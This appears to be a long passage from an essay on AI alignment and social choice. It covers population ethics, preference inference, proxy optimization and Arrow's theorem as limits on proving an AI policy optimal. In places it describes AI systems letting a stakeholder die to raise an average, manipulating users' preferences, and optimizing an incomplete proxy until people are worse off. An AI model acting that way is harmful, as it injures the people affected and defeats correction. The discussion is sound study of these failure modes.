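Stakeholders might also be groups, such as countries or electoral districts. Suppose each district counts equally and is scored by its members' average utility. If Ana has a district to herself and Ben, Chen and Dee share another, A beats B by about 13.7 to 10.7. If Dee has her own district instead and the other three share one, B beats A by about 12.7 to 7.7. Whoever draws the boundaries therefore also chooses the weights. Grouping can still have a legitimate purpose. Each American state has two senators, whatever its population, as part of a compromise to protect small states.

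### Policies that change who exists

So far, the list of stakeholders has been the same for every policy, but some policies affect who is born and how long people live. Baum imagines someone who wants an AI system to adopt a particular set of values and kills everyone who disagrees. If the system follows the values of whoever is alive, it will then adopt the killer's values.

An optimizing system could have similar incentives. Policy A gives Ana, Ben and Chen an average utility of about 6.7. If Ben died, the average for Ana and Chen would be 9.5, so a system that maximized the average for those still alive could raise that average by letting him die. Fixing the list of stakeholders on the day the system starts would prevent this, because Ben's death would then count as a loss to him, but it would also exclude anyone born later.

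Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Philosophers usually score each life by its welfare, meaning how well it goes for the person living it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for them. Ranking outcomes by total welfare can give a different result from ranking them by average welfare. For example, a hundred people at level 1 are a better outcome than ten people at level 8 by total welfare (100 versus 80), but a worse one by average welfare (1 versus 8).

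The result also depends on where zero is set. With a fixed list of people, subtracting a point from everyone's score can't change which policy has the highest total. Here it would reverse the result, because the ten people would have a total of 70 and the hundred a total of 0.

Ranking populations by total welfare leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people living extremely well, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Ranking by average welfare avoids this, but it can favor adding a person whose life is full of suffering over adding people whose lives are worth living. Adding ten people at level 1 to the original ten at level 8 lowers the average to 4.5, while adding one person at level −10 lowers it only to about 6.4. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*,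 calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

Another approach subtracts a fixed amount, say 2, from each person's welfare before adding. The ten people then score 60 and the hundred score −100, so the approach avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But adding a hundred people at level 1 lowers the score by 100, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 12, so the approach again leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius also finds problems with two compromises between the total and the average. One can favor adding a person at −1 over adding two people at +1. The other can favor an unequal population over an equal one that has higher total and average welfare.

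### Why the conditions conflict

Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can avoid all such results. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a simple one with four conditions:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
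- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if some people are at a high level and enough others are at a low one, it would be at least as good for all of them to be at any given level in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

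To see the conflict, consider four populations:

| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| W | 10 at level 100 |
| X | 10 at level 101 and 1,000 at level 1 |
| Y | 1,010 at level 2 |
| Z | 1,010 at level 3 |

Suppose W is a population that fits the quality condition, and that a thousand people are enough for inequality aversion to apply. The argument also works with other numbers. X is at least as good as W, because the original ten people are better off and the added lives are worth living. Y is at least as good as X by inequality aversion, and Z is better than Y because everyone is better off. So Z is better than W. But people at level 3 have very low welfare, so W is at least as good as Z by the quality condition. This is a contradiction, so no ranking can meet all four conditions.

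Someone could give up one of these conditions. Ranking populations by total welfare violates the quality condition, for example, and some philosophers accept the result, known as the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaces that condition with one that is harder to reject. Roughly, it requires that, for some number of excellent lives and some number of lives of terrible suffering, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the lives of suffering together with any number of lives barely worth living. Ranking by total welfare violates this condition too. For example, ten people at level 100 have a total of 1,000, while ten people at −100 and 2,001 people at level 1 have a total of 1,001.

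The theorem keeps egalitarian dominance and adds three conditions. The first is that large enough benefits to enough people can outweigh a slight loss to one. The second is that one person's slight advantage can't justify leaving enough others worse off. The third is that, for some number of suffering lives, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives. Arrhenius proves that no ranking meets all of the theorem's conditions. The theorem relies on the assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare, which some philosophers deny. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs of Arrhenius's results and corrects an apparent problem in the one Arrhenius favors.

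These theorems show that no standard meets all the conditions, so no one can prove that a policy is optimal by such a standard. They don't rule out a proof that a policy maximizes total welfare.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't maximize a single objective function, meaning a score that ranks every possible outcome. Learning the function from people wouldn't help, because any complete ranking would still violate one of the conditions. Designers could accept a violation, as defenders of total welfare do, but Eckersley thinks that would be irresponsible while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement about which condition to give up. The theorems don't establish this last step, which is a moral judgment about designers.

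Many AI systems can avoid the problem, because the same people will exist whichever policy the system follows. Software that schedules home batteries, for example, can treat its list of households as fixed. The conflict between W, X, Y and Z then disappears, since it depends on comparing populations of different sizes. Eckersley argues that the theorems matter even for present systems with limited influence, because the same tensions already arise in smaller decisions. Software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests makes trade-offs between people's life spans, quality of life and fertility. Assuming a fixed population therefore works for the battery software but not for the medical software, and it would be hard to defend for an AI system that managed a whole economy for decades.

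Eckersley's own solution is to make the objective uncertain. One method is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others open. His first "uncertainty theorem" shows that at least two comparisons have to stay open. If only the comparison between W and Z is open, the other three still settle it by implying that Z is better than W.

The other method assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons that the conditions require. The probabilities of violating them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities must be 25 percent or more. Eckersley's second theorem generalizes this to a cycle of *n* comparisons, where the probabilities of violation can't all be below 1/*n*.

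Arrhenius concedes that his proof of the 2000 theorem requires a complete ranking, but he doubts that incomplete rankings avoid the impossibility. If only welfare matters and we can compare it between people, it is hard to see why we couldn't compare a very happy population with a barely happy one. Denying that we can compare people's welfare would lead to impossibility results like Arrow's theorem, which "Combining rankings" covers. His 2011 theorem doesn't assume completeness. Its conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, so leaving the two unranked violates them. A partial ordering can therefore avoid the contradiction only if we relax the conditions, for example by requiring merely that one population not be worse than another. Eckersley treats leaving two populations unranked as a weaker kind of failure.

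A partial ordering also weakens what "optimal" can mean. In a complete ranking, if no alternative is better than a policy, the policy is at least as good as all of them. This doesn't follow in a partial ordering. For example, if the comparisons between W and Z and between X and Y are open, nothing is better than X and nothing is better than Z, but neither X nor Z is at least as good as the other. A proof could show that the system's policy has no better alternative, but the same would be true of a policy that led to a very different world. Pareto optimality also requires only that no alternative be better, which is why A, B and C all passed that test. The tolerance ε becomes meaningless too, because there is no score to measure it with.

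The system must still act when the comparison between its options is open. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these strategies is ideal. He also suggests treating the open options as equally good, but this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose plan Y is worse than plan Z, but the comparisons of plan W with Y and with Z are both open. The system could switch from Z to W and later from W to Y, never choosing a plan worse than its current one, and still end up with Y. To prevent this, it would have to record the plans it had given up and compare each new plan with all of them.

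## What an interest is and whether it can be inferred

Once designers have a list of stakeholders, they need a utility function for each one. The best policy can depend on whether these functions measure preferences or well-being. Suppose Ben gambles online most evenings and loses more than he can afford, and policy B would keep his favorite betting site open. In the original table, B gives him a utility of 5 and has the highest minimum utility of any policy. If that 5 reflects only his choices, and his well-being under B would be 2, then using well-being lowers B's minimum to 2. Policy C, with a minimum of 3, is then the best.

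### Preference and well-being

An expressed preference is one that a person states or reveals by choosing. Designers can observe such preferences, and relying on them avoids telling people how to live. If Ben's interests are his expressed preferences, the betting site is good for him because he keeps using it. But according to *The Specification Trap* (2025), someone who ranks one option above another may be expressing a deep commitment or a momentary whim, going along with other people, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the AI does later. Ben may also contradict himself, blocking the site each morning and unblocking it each night. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons, with no clear answer about which layer should be authoritative.

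An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. If Ben gambles because he believes a losing streak makes a win more likely, learning the odds might change his mind. But many people addicted to gambling already know the odds. If Ben were one of them, we would have to imagine him without his craving, and someone would have to decide which of his other desires to remove along with it.

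In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to all of humanity in his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. He added that people would be more like who they wish they were, and the AI would act where their wishes then agreed. If Ben wishes he were someone who didn't gamble, his extrapolated self would presumably reject the betting site. But nobody can observe that extrapolated self, so a proof would depend on a theory of how people change when they learn and reflect. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider it far from clear how to put such principles into practice.

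Well-being, which population ethics calls welfare, can differ from what a person wants. Some theories of well-being count only pleasure and suffering, while others list goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. Under most of these theories, the betting site is bad for Ben because he loses money and sleep. But someone has to choose the theory, and a system that follows it may override a person's considered choice. If Ben prefers, after careful thought, one exciting evening a week to a larger pension, a system that measures only his savings will treat that preference as a mistake.

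Defining interests as well-being handles preferences formed under deprivation better than the alternatives. A person who grew up with no chance of an education may not want one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, note that people adapt their preferences to what is available. Adapting in this way isn't like learning a fact, so the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and giving people more facts may not reverse the change.

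An AI system could also cause such changes. If it can influence what Ben wants, it can raise his score by making him want something easy to provide. *Constructive Alignment* objects that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish this from respecting his choices.

### Values without a common scale

Whichever account designers choose, a utility function gives every outcome a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such numbers often can't represent people's values. They imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary abroad should make the person prefer to move, and it may well not. A utility function can't represent this, because given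 any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent can't have gaps in its preferences, since someone could lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, much as the system in the last section went from plan Z to W to Y. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the agent can avoid this with the same remedy, by checking each new option against those it has already given up. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

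Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health, so a record of preferences omits the reasons that would guide someone facing a new kind of choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes developers who train language models on people's comparisons between answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected, rather than with preferences. A good assistant would help the person deciding whether to emigrate understand both options, without pretending to know which is better. It would also refuse to help an angry user hurt somebody. Developers already do something like this when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether the raters would personally enjoy it.

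Norms can also protect people whose preferences would be outweighed if everyone's were added up. Suppose most users would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment favors building it, but a norm could give copyright holders a veto. On this view, there would be many AI systems with different norms rather than a single system that maximizes humanity's aggregate preferences. Developers would try to prove that an assistant follows its norms, such as always telling users about a certain kind of risk, rather than that it serves users optimally.

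The best reply to this critique starts from what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. They think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost, and they suggest using ranges or lists of numbers where values conflict. Their ideal assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers. The people who negotiate the norms also need a reason to favor one norm over another, and that reason will usually be how the norm affects their interests. The question of what an interest is therefore still has to be answered, but at an earlier stage, when people negotiate the norms.

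Ranges also show which claims of optimality still hold when values are incomparable. Suppose Ben's values leave his utility anywhere from 2 to 6 under policy B and from 3 to 5 under policy C, while the rest of the table stays the same. The total for B is then between 11 and 15 and the total for C between 16 and 18, so A still has the highest total, at 20. But the minimum for B is between 2 and 4, while the minimum for C is 3, so nobody can prove which has the higher minimum.

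### Why behavior doesn't determine preferences

Most methods for finding utilities start from behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a person's reward function, the utilities they are pursuing step by step, from what they do. Suppose Ana takes tea whenever she can choose between tea and coffee. She may like tea and choose rationally, like coffee but reliably choose the wrong drink, or have no preference and reach for the tea by reflex.

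Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation is enough to decide between such explanations. They split a person into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior. The theorem assumes the observer already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation, so further data would add nothing.

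The potential loss is large. Suppose tea and coffee are each worth between −1 and 1 to Ana. A robot that always brings tea could lose her 2 points, the most possible, if she loves coffee and hates tea. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, if any reward function is possible, every policy has a worst-case expected loss of at least half the maximum.

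Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits Ana must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, since running the planner on the reward function does exactly that. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of her behavior.
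2. A few extra lines turn a description of her behavior into a bad explanation. One version says that she wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another says that she gets 1 point for doing whatever she does and chooses perfectly. A third reverses both her goals and her planner, so she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. All three are close to the shortest possible length.
3. The same reversal works on a sensible explanation. Adding two minus signs makes every goal its opposite and every sound decision a blunder, with the same behavior and almost the same length.

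We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ana wants from what she most wants to avoid. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the bad ones, because it must describe in detail how people go wrong. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

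### What assumptions can add

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they make mistakes, and that we didn't get these assumptions from observation alone. An AI system also needs such assumptions to infer what people want.

The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often. In the standard version, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to β times its reward, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. This rules out the possibility that Ana likes coffee but reliably picks tea. It also means that systematic errors get mistaken for preferences. If Ben bets every night because of a bias, each bet counts as more evidence that he values betting. *From Observation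 to Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers often treat raters' biases as flaws in data quality, which they hope to fix through better auditing and collection. But collecting more data of the same kind won't correct a bias that raters share.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A system would then give more weight to what Ben decides after long thought than to what he does at midnight. They say this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but they don't prove that it does.

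*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes that researchers can also learn how people make mistakes from cases where the goal is already known, such as someone playing chess to win. This assumes that people make similar mistakes when researchers don't know their goals.

Interests might also be inferred by looking inside the decision-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and think her cards are better than his, or she may want to flatter Bob and think from his confident manner that he will win. Nobody can yet read a human brain to find out which. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she used her cards or Bob's manner, provided the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean.

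The *Specification Trap* critique goes further and describes the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function as a moral commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". That is fair, but some assumptions are still better than others. It is far more plausible that Ana usually drinks what she likes than that she never does.

### Recent results on identifying rewards

Researchers have recently studied what an observer can learn after making such assumptions. Even if the observer assumes perfect rationality, more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. Suppose Ana goes home from work by train and changes at a station on the way. A reward function that gives her 10 points for getting home predicts this journey. So does one that also gives her 6 points for boarding the first train and subtracts 6 for leaving the station, since the total is still 10. If the railway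 later runs the first train straight to her home, the second function still gives 6 points for boarding but no longer subtracts 6 at the station. A system using it would therefore choose the train over a new bus that Ana likes slightly better.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behavior in one environment identifies a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind, which depend on the state a person is in and cancel out over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards consistent with the same behavior can differ in any way in situations the person never reaches. This matters because a powerful AI system is likely to create new situations.

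One remedy is to watch a rational person in many environments, such as before and after the railway changes its routes. Another is to fix some rewards by convention, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero everywhere. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the true reward function is simple, such as being zero in most places. This assumption helps choose among explanations once we assume a planner, so it doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

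The number of options also limits what an observer can learn. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) models a person whose reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. If the person chooses among *k* actions and *k* − 1 is less than *d*, their response to one fixed policy can't reveal all the weights. With three actions, for instance, the response provides two independent equations, too few to find four weights.

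People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose average loss, compared with choosing the best option all along, shrinks toward zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. But no method can be sure of learning how much better the best option is than the others, because someone who gains 1 point from tea and someone who gains 10 may both settle on tea.

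If the person's choices approach the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can recover the sizes as well. Suppose Ana ends up choosing tea 73 percent of the time. With a β of 1, tea is worth 1 point more to her than coffee, but with a β of 0.1 it is worth 10 points more. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze takes β as known. Learning every stakeholder's favorite policy is enough to tell whether one policy is best for all of them, but adding up their utilities requires the sizes.

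Inferred rewards can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off time, distance, hills and safety, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice suits these methods unusually well because people make many similar trips and usually want to reach their destination. It is much harder to infer what people want a city to provide, or an economy to provide over several decades.

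### Why optimizing makes omissions worse

A specification can also leave something out, even if everything it includes is correct. A system that barely optimizes such a specification may do little harm, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions a system that keeps optimizing it will do unlimited harm.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete. The person gives a robot a proxy, a score that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot raises it as far as it can. Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most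 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with the values in the first row:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Highest true total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

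At first the system uses spare resources and everyone gains. After that, it can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and people end up worse off than when it started. A proof that the system had maximized the proxy would be correct despite this loss.

The general theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, a robot that keeps optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. Diminishing returns are one common reason the first condition holds, since each further gain in revenue is worth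 less and is harder to achieve.

The first condition is also necessary. Suppose one unit of well-being can always be traded for one unit of revenue, and the person values the two equally. Then a robot that maximizes revenue destroys well-being, but the total value to the person never changes.

The theorem also applies to omitting a stakeholder, if we treat each stakeholder's utility as an attribute of the world. Leaving Dee off the list gives the system an incomplete proxy. Where the theorem's conditions hold, a more capable optimizer then leaves Dee worse off and eventually makes the overall outcome worse.

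Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work in the model. One forbids the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. In the example, diversity and well-being stay at 5, so revenue and engagement can rise only to 5 each, which happens to give the highest total. Such a robot would be hard to build because it would have to leave unchanged a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

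The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts. The worst case is then so bad that the person should switch the robot off at once. Updating can work if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only when improving the proxy requires those resources. Small enough steps then always help, provided the proxy contains the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. The person must be able to change the proxy or stop the robot before it goes too far.

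Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. The robot leaves omitted attributes alone, and at each step the person gives it a proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources. If the utility and cost functions are suitably smooth and curved, this process converges to the best possible state. No single proxy has to list every attribute, but the person has to know at every step how much each one matters. With many stakeholders, someone would have to find this out for each of them.

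### From inferred utilities to people

A proof can apply to real people if there is a limit on how wrong their inferred utilities are. Suppose each of the utilities for Ana, Ben and Chen is inferred to within half a point of its true value. Policy A has an inferred total of 20, so its true total is at least 18.5. Policy C has an inferred total of 17, so its true total is at most 18.5, and B's maximum is lower. A is therefore at least as good as B and C. In general, if each of *n* people's utilities is off by at most δ, the policy with the highest inferred total has a true total at most 2*n*δ below the best available.

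But behavior alone can't establish that limit, because under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem Ana's true utilities could be the reverse of the inferred ones. Assistance games, in which a robot acts while uncertain what people want, still need a planner, which is a model of how wants lead to actions. Designers could require a proof to hold for several planners, just as the formula requires it to hold for several world models. If they include every possible planner, they can't even prove that Ana should have tea. If they include only planners under which people usually choose what they like, they can prove it, and the proof applies to Ana if she usually chooses what she likes.

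## Combining rankings

Even if nobody can measure utilities reliably, designers might still find out how each stakeholder ranks the policies. Ana only has to say that she prefers A to B, not by how much, and nobody needs to compare her gains with Ben's. An aggregation rule can then use only the rankings.

### Majority cycles

In the running example, Ana ranks the policies A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Chen ranks them C, A, B. One natural rule compares policies two at a time and lets the majority decide. Ana and Chen prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chen prefer C to A, so every policy loses to another by two votes to one. If a policy is optimal only when no majority prefers an alternative, none of the three is optimal, so no developer can prove that one is. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's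 Theorem* (2014) introduces them with these same three rankings.

No other voting rule can produce a winner here without favoring a person or a policy. Suppose we replace A with B, B with C, and C with A in every ranking. Ana's ranking becomes Ben's, Ben's becomes Chen's, and Chen's becomes Ana's, so the three rankings are the same but belong to different people. A rule that treats all people alike and all policies alike must therefore result in a tie.

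With more people, such rules usually do pick a winner, but they can disagree about which. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities form a cycle here too. A rule called ranked pairs breaks it by ignoring the closest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

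### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow took a more general approach in 1950. Instead of studying rules one at a time, he listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. In his framework, a rule takes everyone's ranking and returns a single collective ranking, with ties allowed. There are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
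- Collective ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one policy to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two policies depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

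Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three policies.

Majority voting fails the second condition, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count fails independence. In the running example, all three policies tie on 3 points. If Ben changes his ranking from B, C, A to C, B, A, the scores become 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. A is now ahead of B, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

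Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, starts from a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. With three policies, his first proof goes as follows:

1. If everyone ranks B either first or last, the collective ranking must also put B first or last. Suppose instead that it has A no lower than B, and B no lower than C. Now have everyone who prefers A to C move C above A, without moving B from its end of their ranking. Nobody's comparison of B with A or with C changes, so by independence the collective ranking still has A no lower than B and B no lower than C. That puts A no lower than C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so unanimity requires C to be higher, which is a contradiction.
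2. Start with everyone ranking B last, so that B is also last collectively. Then let people move B to first place, one person at a time. When everyone has done so, B is first collectively. By step 1, B is never in the middle along the way, so it must jump from last to first when one particular person moves it. Suppose that person is Ben.
3. Ben decides between A and C. Take any rankings in which he prefers A to C, and have him put B between them. Have everyone who moved before him in step 2 put B first, and everyone who came after him put B last. None of this affects how anyone compares A with C. Everyone now compares A with B as they did just before Ben's move, when B was collectively last, so A is above B. Everyone compares B with C as they did just after his move, when B was first, so B is above C. A is therefore above C, whatever the others think. The same argument works if Ben prefers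 C to A.
4. Repeating the argument with C in the place of B shows that somebody decides between A and B. It must be Ben, because his move in step 2 reversed the collective order of A and B while everyone else's ranking stayed the same. Using A in the place of B shows that he also decides between B and C, so he is a dictator.

A dictator in this sense is a person whose strict preferences the rule copies, and they need no power outside the rule. If a developer used such a rule, a proof that the system was optimal for the group would show only that it was optimal for Ben.

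Arrow's theorem is beyond dispute, but one can still question its conditions. Arrow described them as value judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he recognized cases where a rule shouldn't meet them all.

### Reasons to misreport

The theorem assumes the rankings are known, but designers usually have to ask people for them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have one vote each, and the rule breaks ties alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, each policy gets one vote and A wins the tie, which is Ben's worst result. If Ben votes for C instead, C wins by two votes to one, and he prefers C to A.

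The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that changing the voting rule won't get rid of this problem. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. Any strategyproof rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and under which at least three policies can win, has a dictator. Fickinger and colleagues apply this theorem to robots that learn from several people.

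The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from Arrow's theorem. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow shows this by turning a strategyproof voting rule into a collective ranking. The ranking places policy A above policy B if A wins when both are moved to the top of everyone's ranking, with each person's order of the two unchanged. Strategyproofness implies that a winner keeps winning as long as nobody moves another policy above it. The comparison between A and B therefore can't depend on where people rank C, which is Arrow's independence condition. The collective ranking also meets Arrow's other conditions, except the one that rules out a dictator. By his theorem, it must then have a dictator, and that person always gets their favorite policy under the original voting rule.

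The theorem applies to people who rate AI systems as well. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the rater wants. (Using the median would prevent this, as "Weaker claims that can be proved" explains.)

The theorem implies that under every such rule, lying about one's ranking sometimes helps, but not that it always does. People may not know enough about each other's rankings to take advantage, though Conitzer and colleagues point out that designers often can't guarantee this ignorance. Rules that use chance can avoid this problem. For example, the system could draw one person's name at random and follow that person's ranking, so nobody would have a reason to lie. But it would then sometimes choose a policy that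 everyone else hates.

### Rights against unanimity

The economist Amartya Sen considered whether a rule for choosing a policy can protect minimal individual rights. He required that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives that differ only in something private, such as the color of their own walls. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee this for every combination of rankings while also never choosing an alternative when everyone prefers the same other one. His result does not depend on a collective ranking or the independence condition.

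His example involves one copy of Lady Chatterley's Lover, a prudish man and a lewd one. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, which rules out giving it to him. The lewd man prefers reading it himself to nobody reading it, which rules out having nobody read it. The only option left is to give it to the lewd man, but both men would rather the prude read it.

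Respecting both men's rights therefore leads to a result that isn't Pareto optimal. If a specification requires an AI system to respect such rights and also to be Pareto optimal, there may be no policy that meets it.

### Computer-checked proofs

Computer scientists have verified these theorems with the kind of tools they use to verify software. Nipkow wrote out Geanakoplos's first proof in full for Isabelle, a proof checker. The original was about a page and a half long, and the Isabelle version was about six pages. He found no errors in the first proof, but two of its statements needed more detailed arguments. Geanakoplos's third proof was missing a case even in its published version, and Nipkow found missing cases in a textbook version too. He repaired the proof and then used Arrow's theorem to verify the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

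In *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, Tang and Lin (2009) used a computer for part of their proof of Arrow's theorem. They first showed by hand that if a rule could meet Arrow's conditions for a larger group or a longer list of policies, another rule could meet them for a smaller group or a shorter list. For instance, making two people always vote alike turns a rule for three people into a rule for two. The computer therefore had to check only the case of two people and three policies.

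Without ties, each person can rank three policies in 6 ways, so two people can have 36 combinations of rankings. A rule assigns one of 6 collective rankings to each combination, which makes 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. That is too many to check one by one, so the program built rules up one combination at a time and dropped any partial rule as soon as it broke unanimity or independence. In less than a second it found that only two rules meet both conditions, one copying the first person's ranking and the other copying the second's. Tang and Lin also adapted the method to Sen's theorem.

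Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) report that others have since used Isabelle to check further impossibility theorems about voting. All these proofs show that certain rules don't exist, so they can't be used to certify an AI system. Formal methods can also give positive, though more modest, guarantees about voting. *Automated Reasoning for SCT* (Endriss, 2019) mentions researchers who checked that computer programs correctly implement voting rules.

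### Mishra's argument

Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, makes a similar argument about AI. Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Mishra treats the raters as voters and concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model this way while treating every rater equally. He also concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic procedure can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one rater, and so that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

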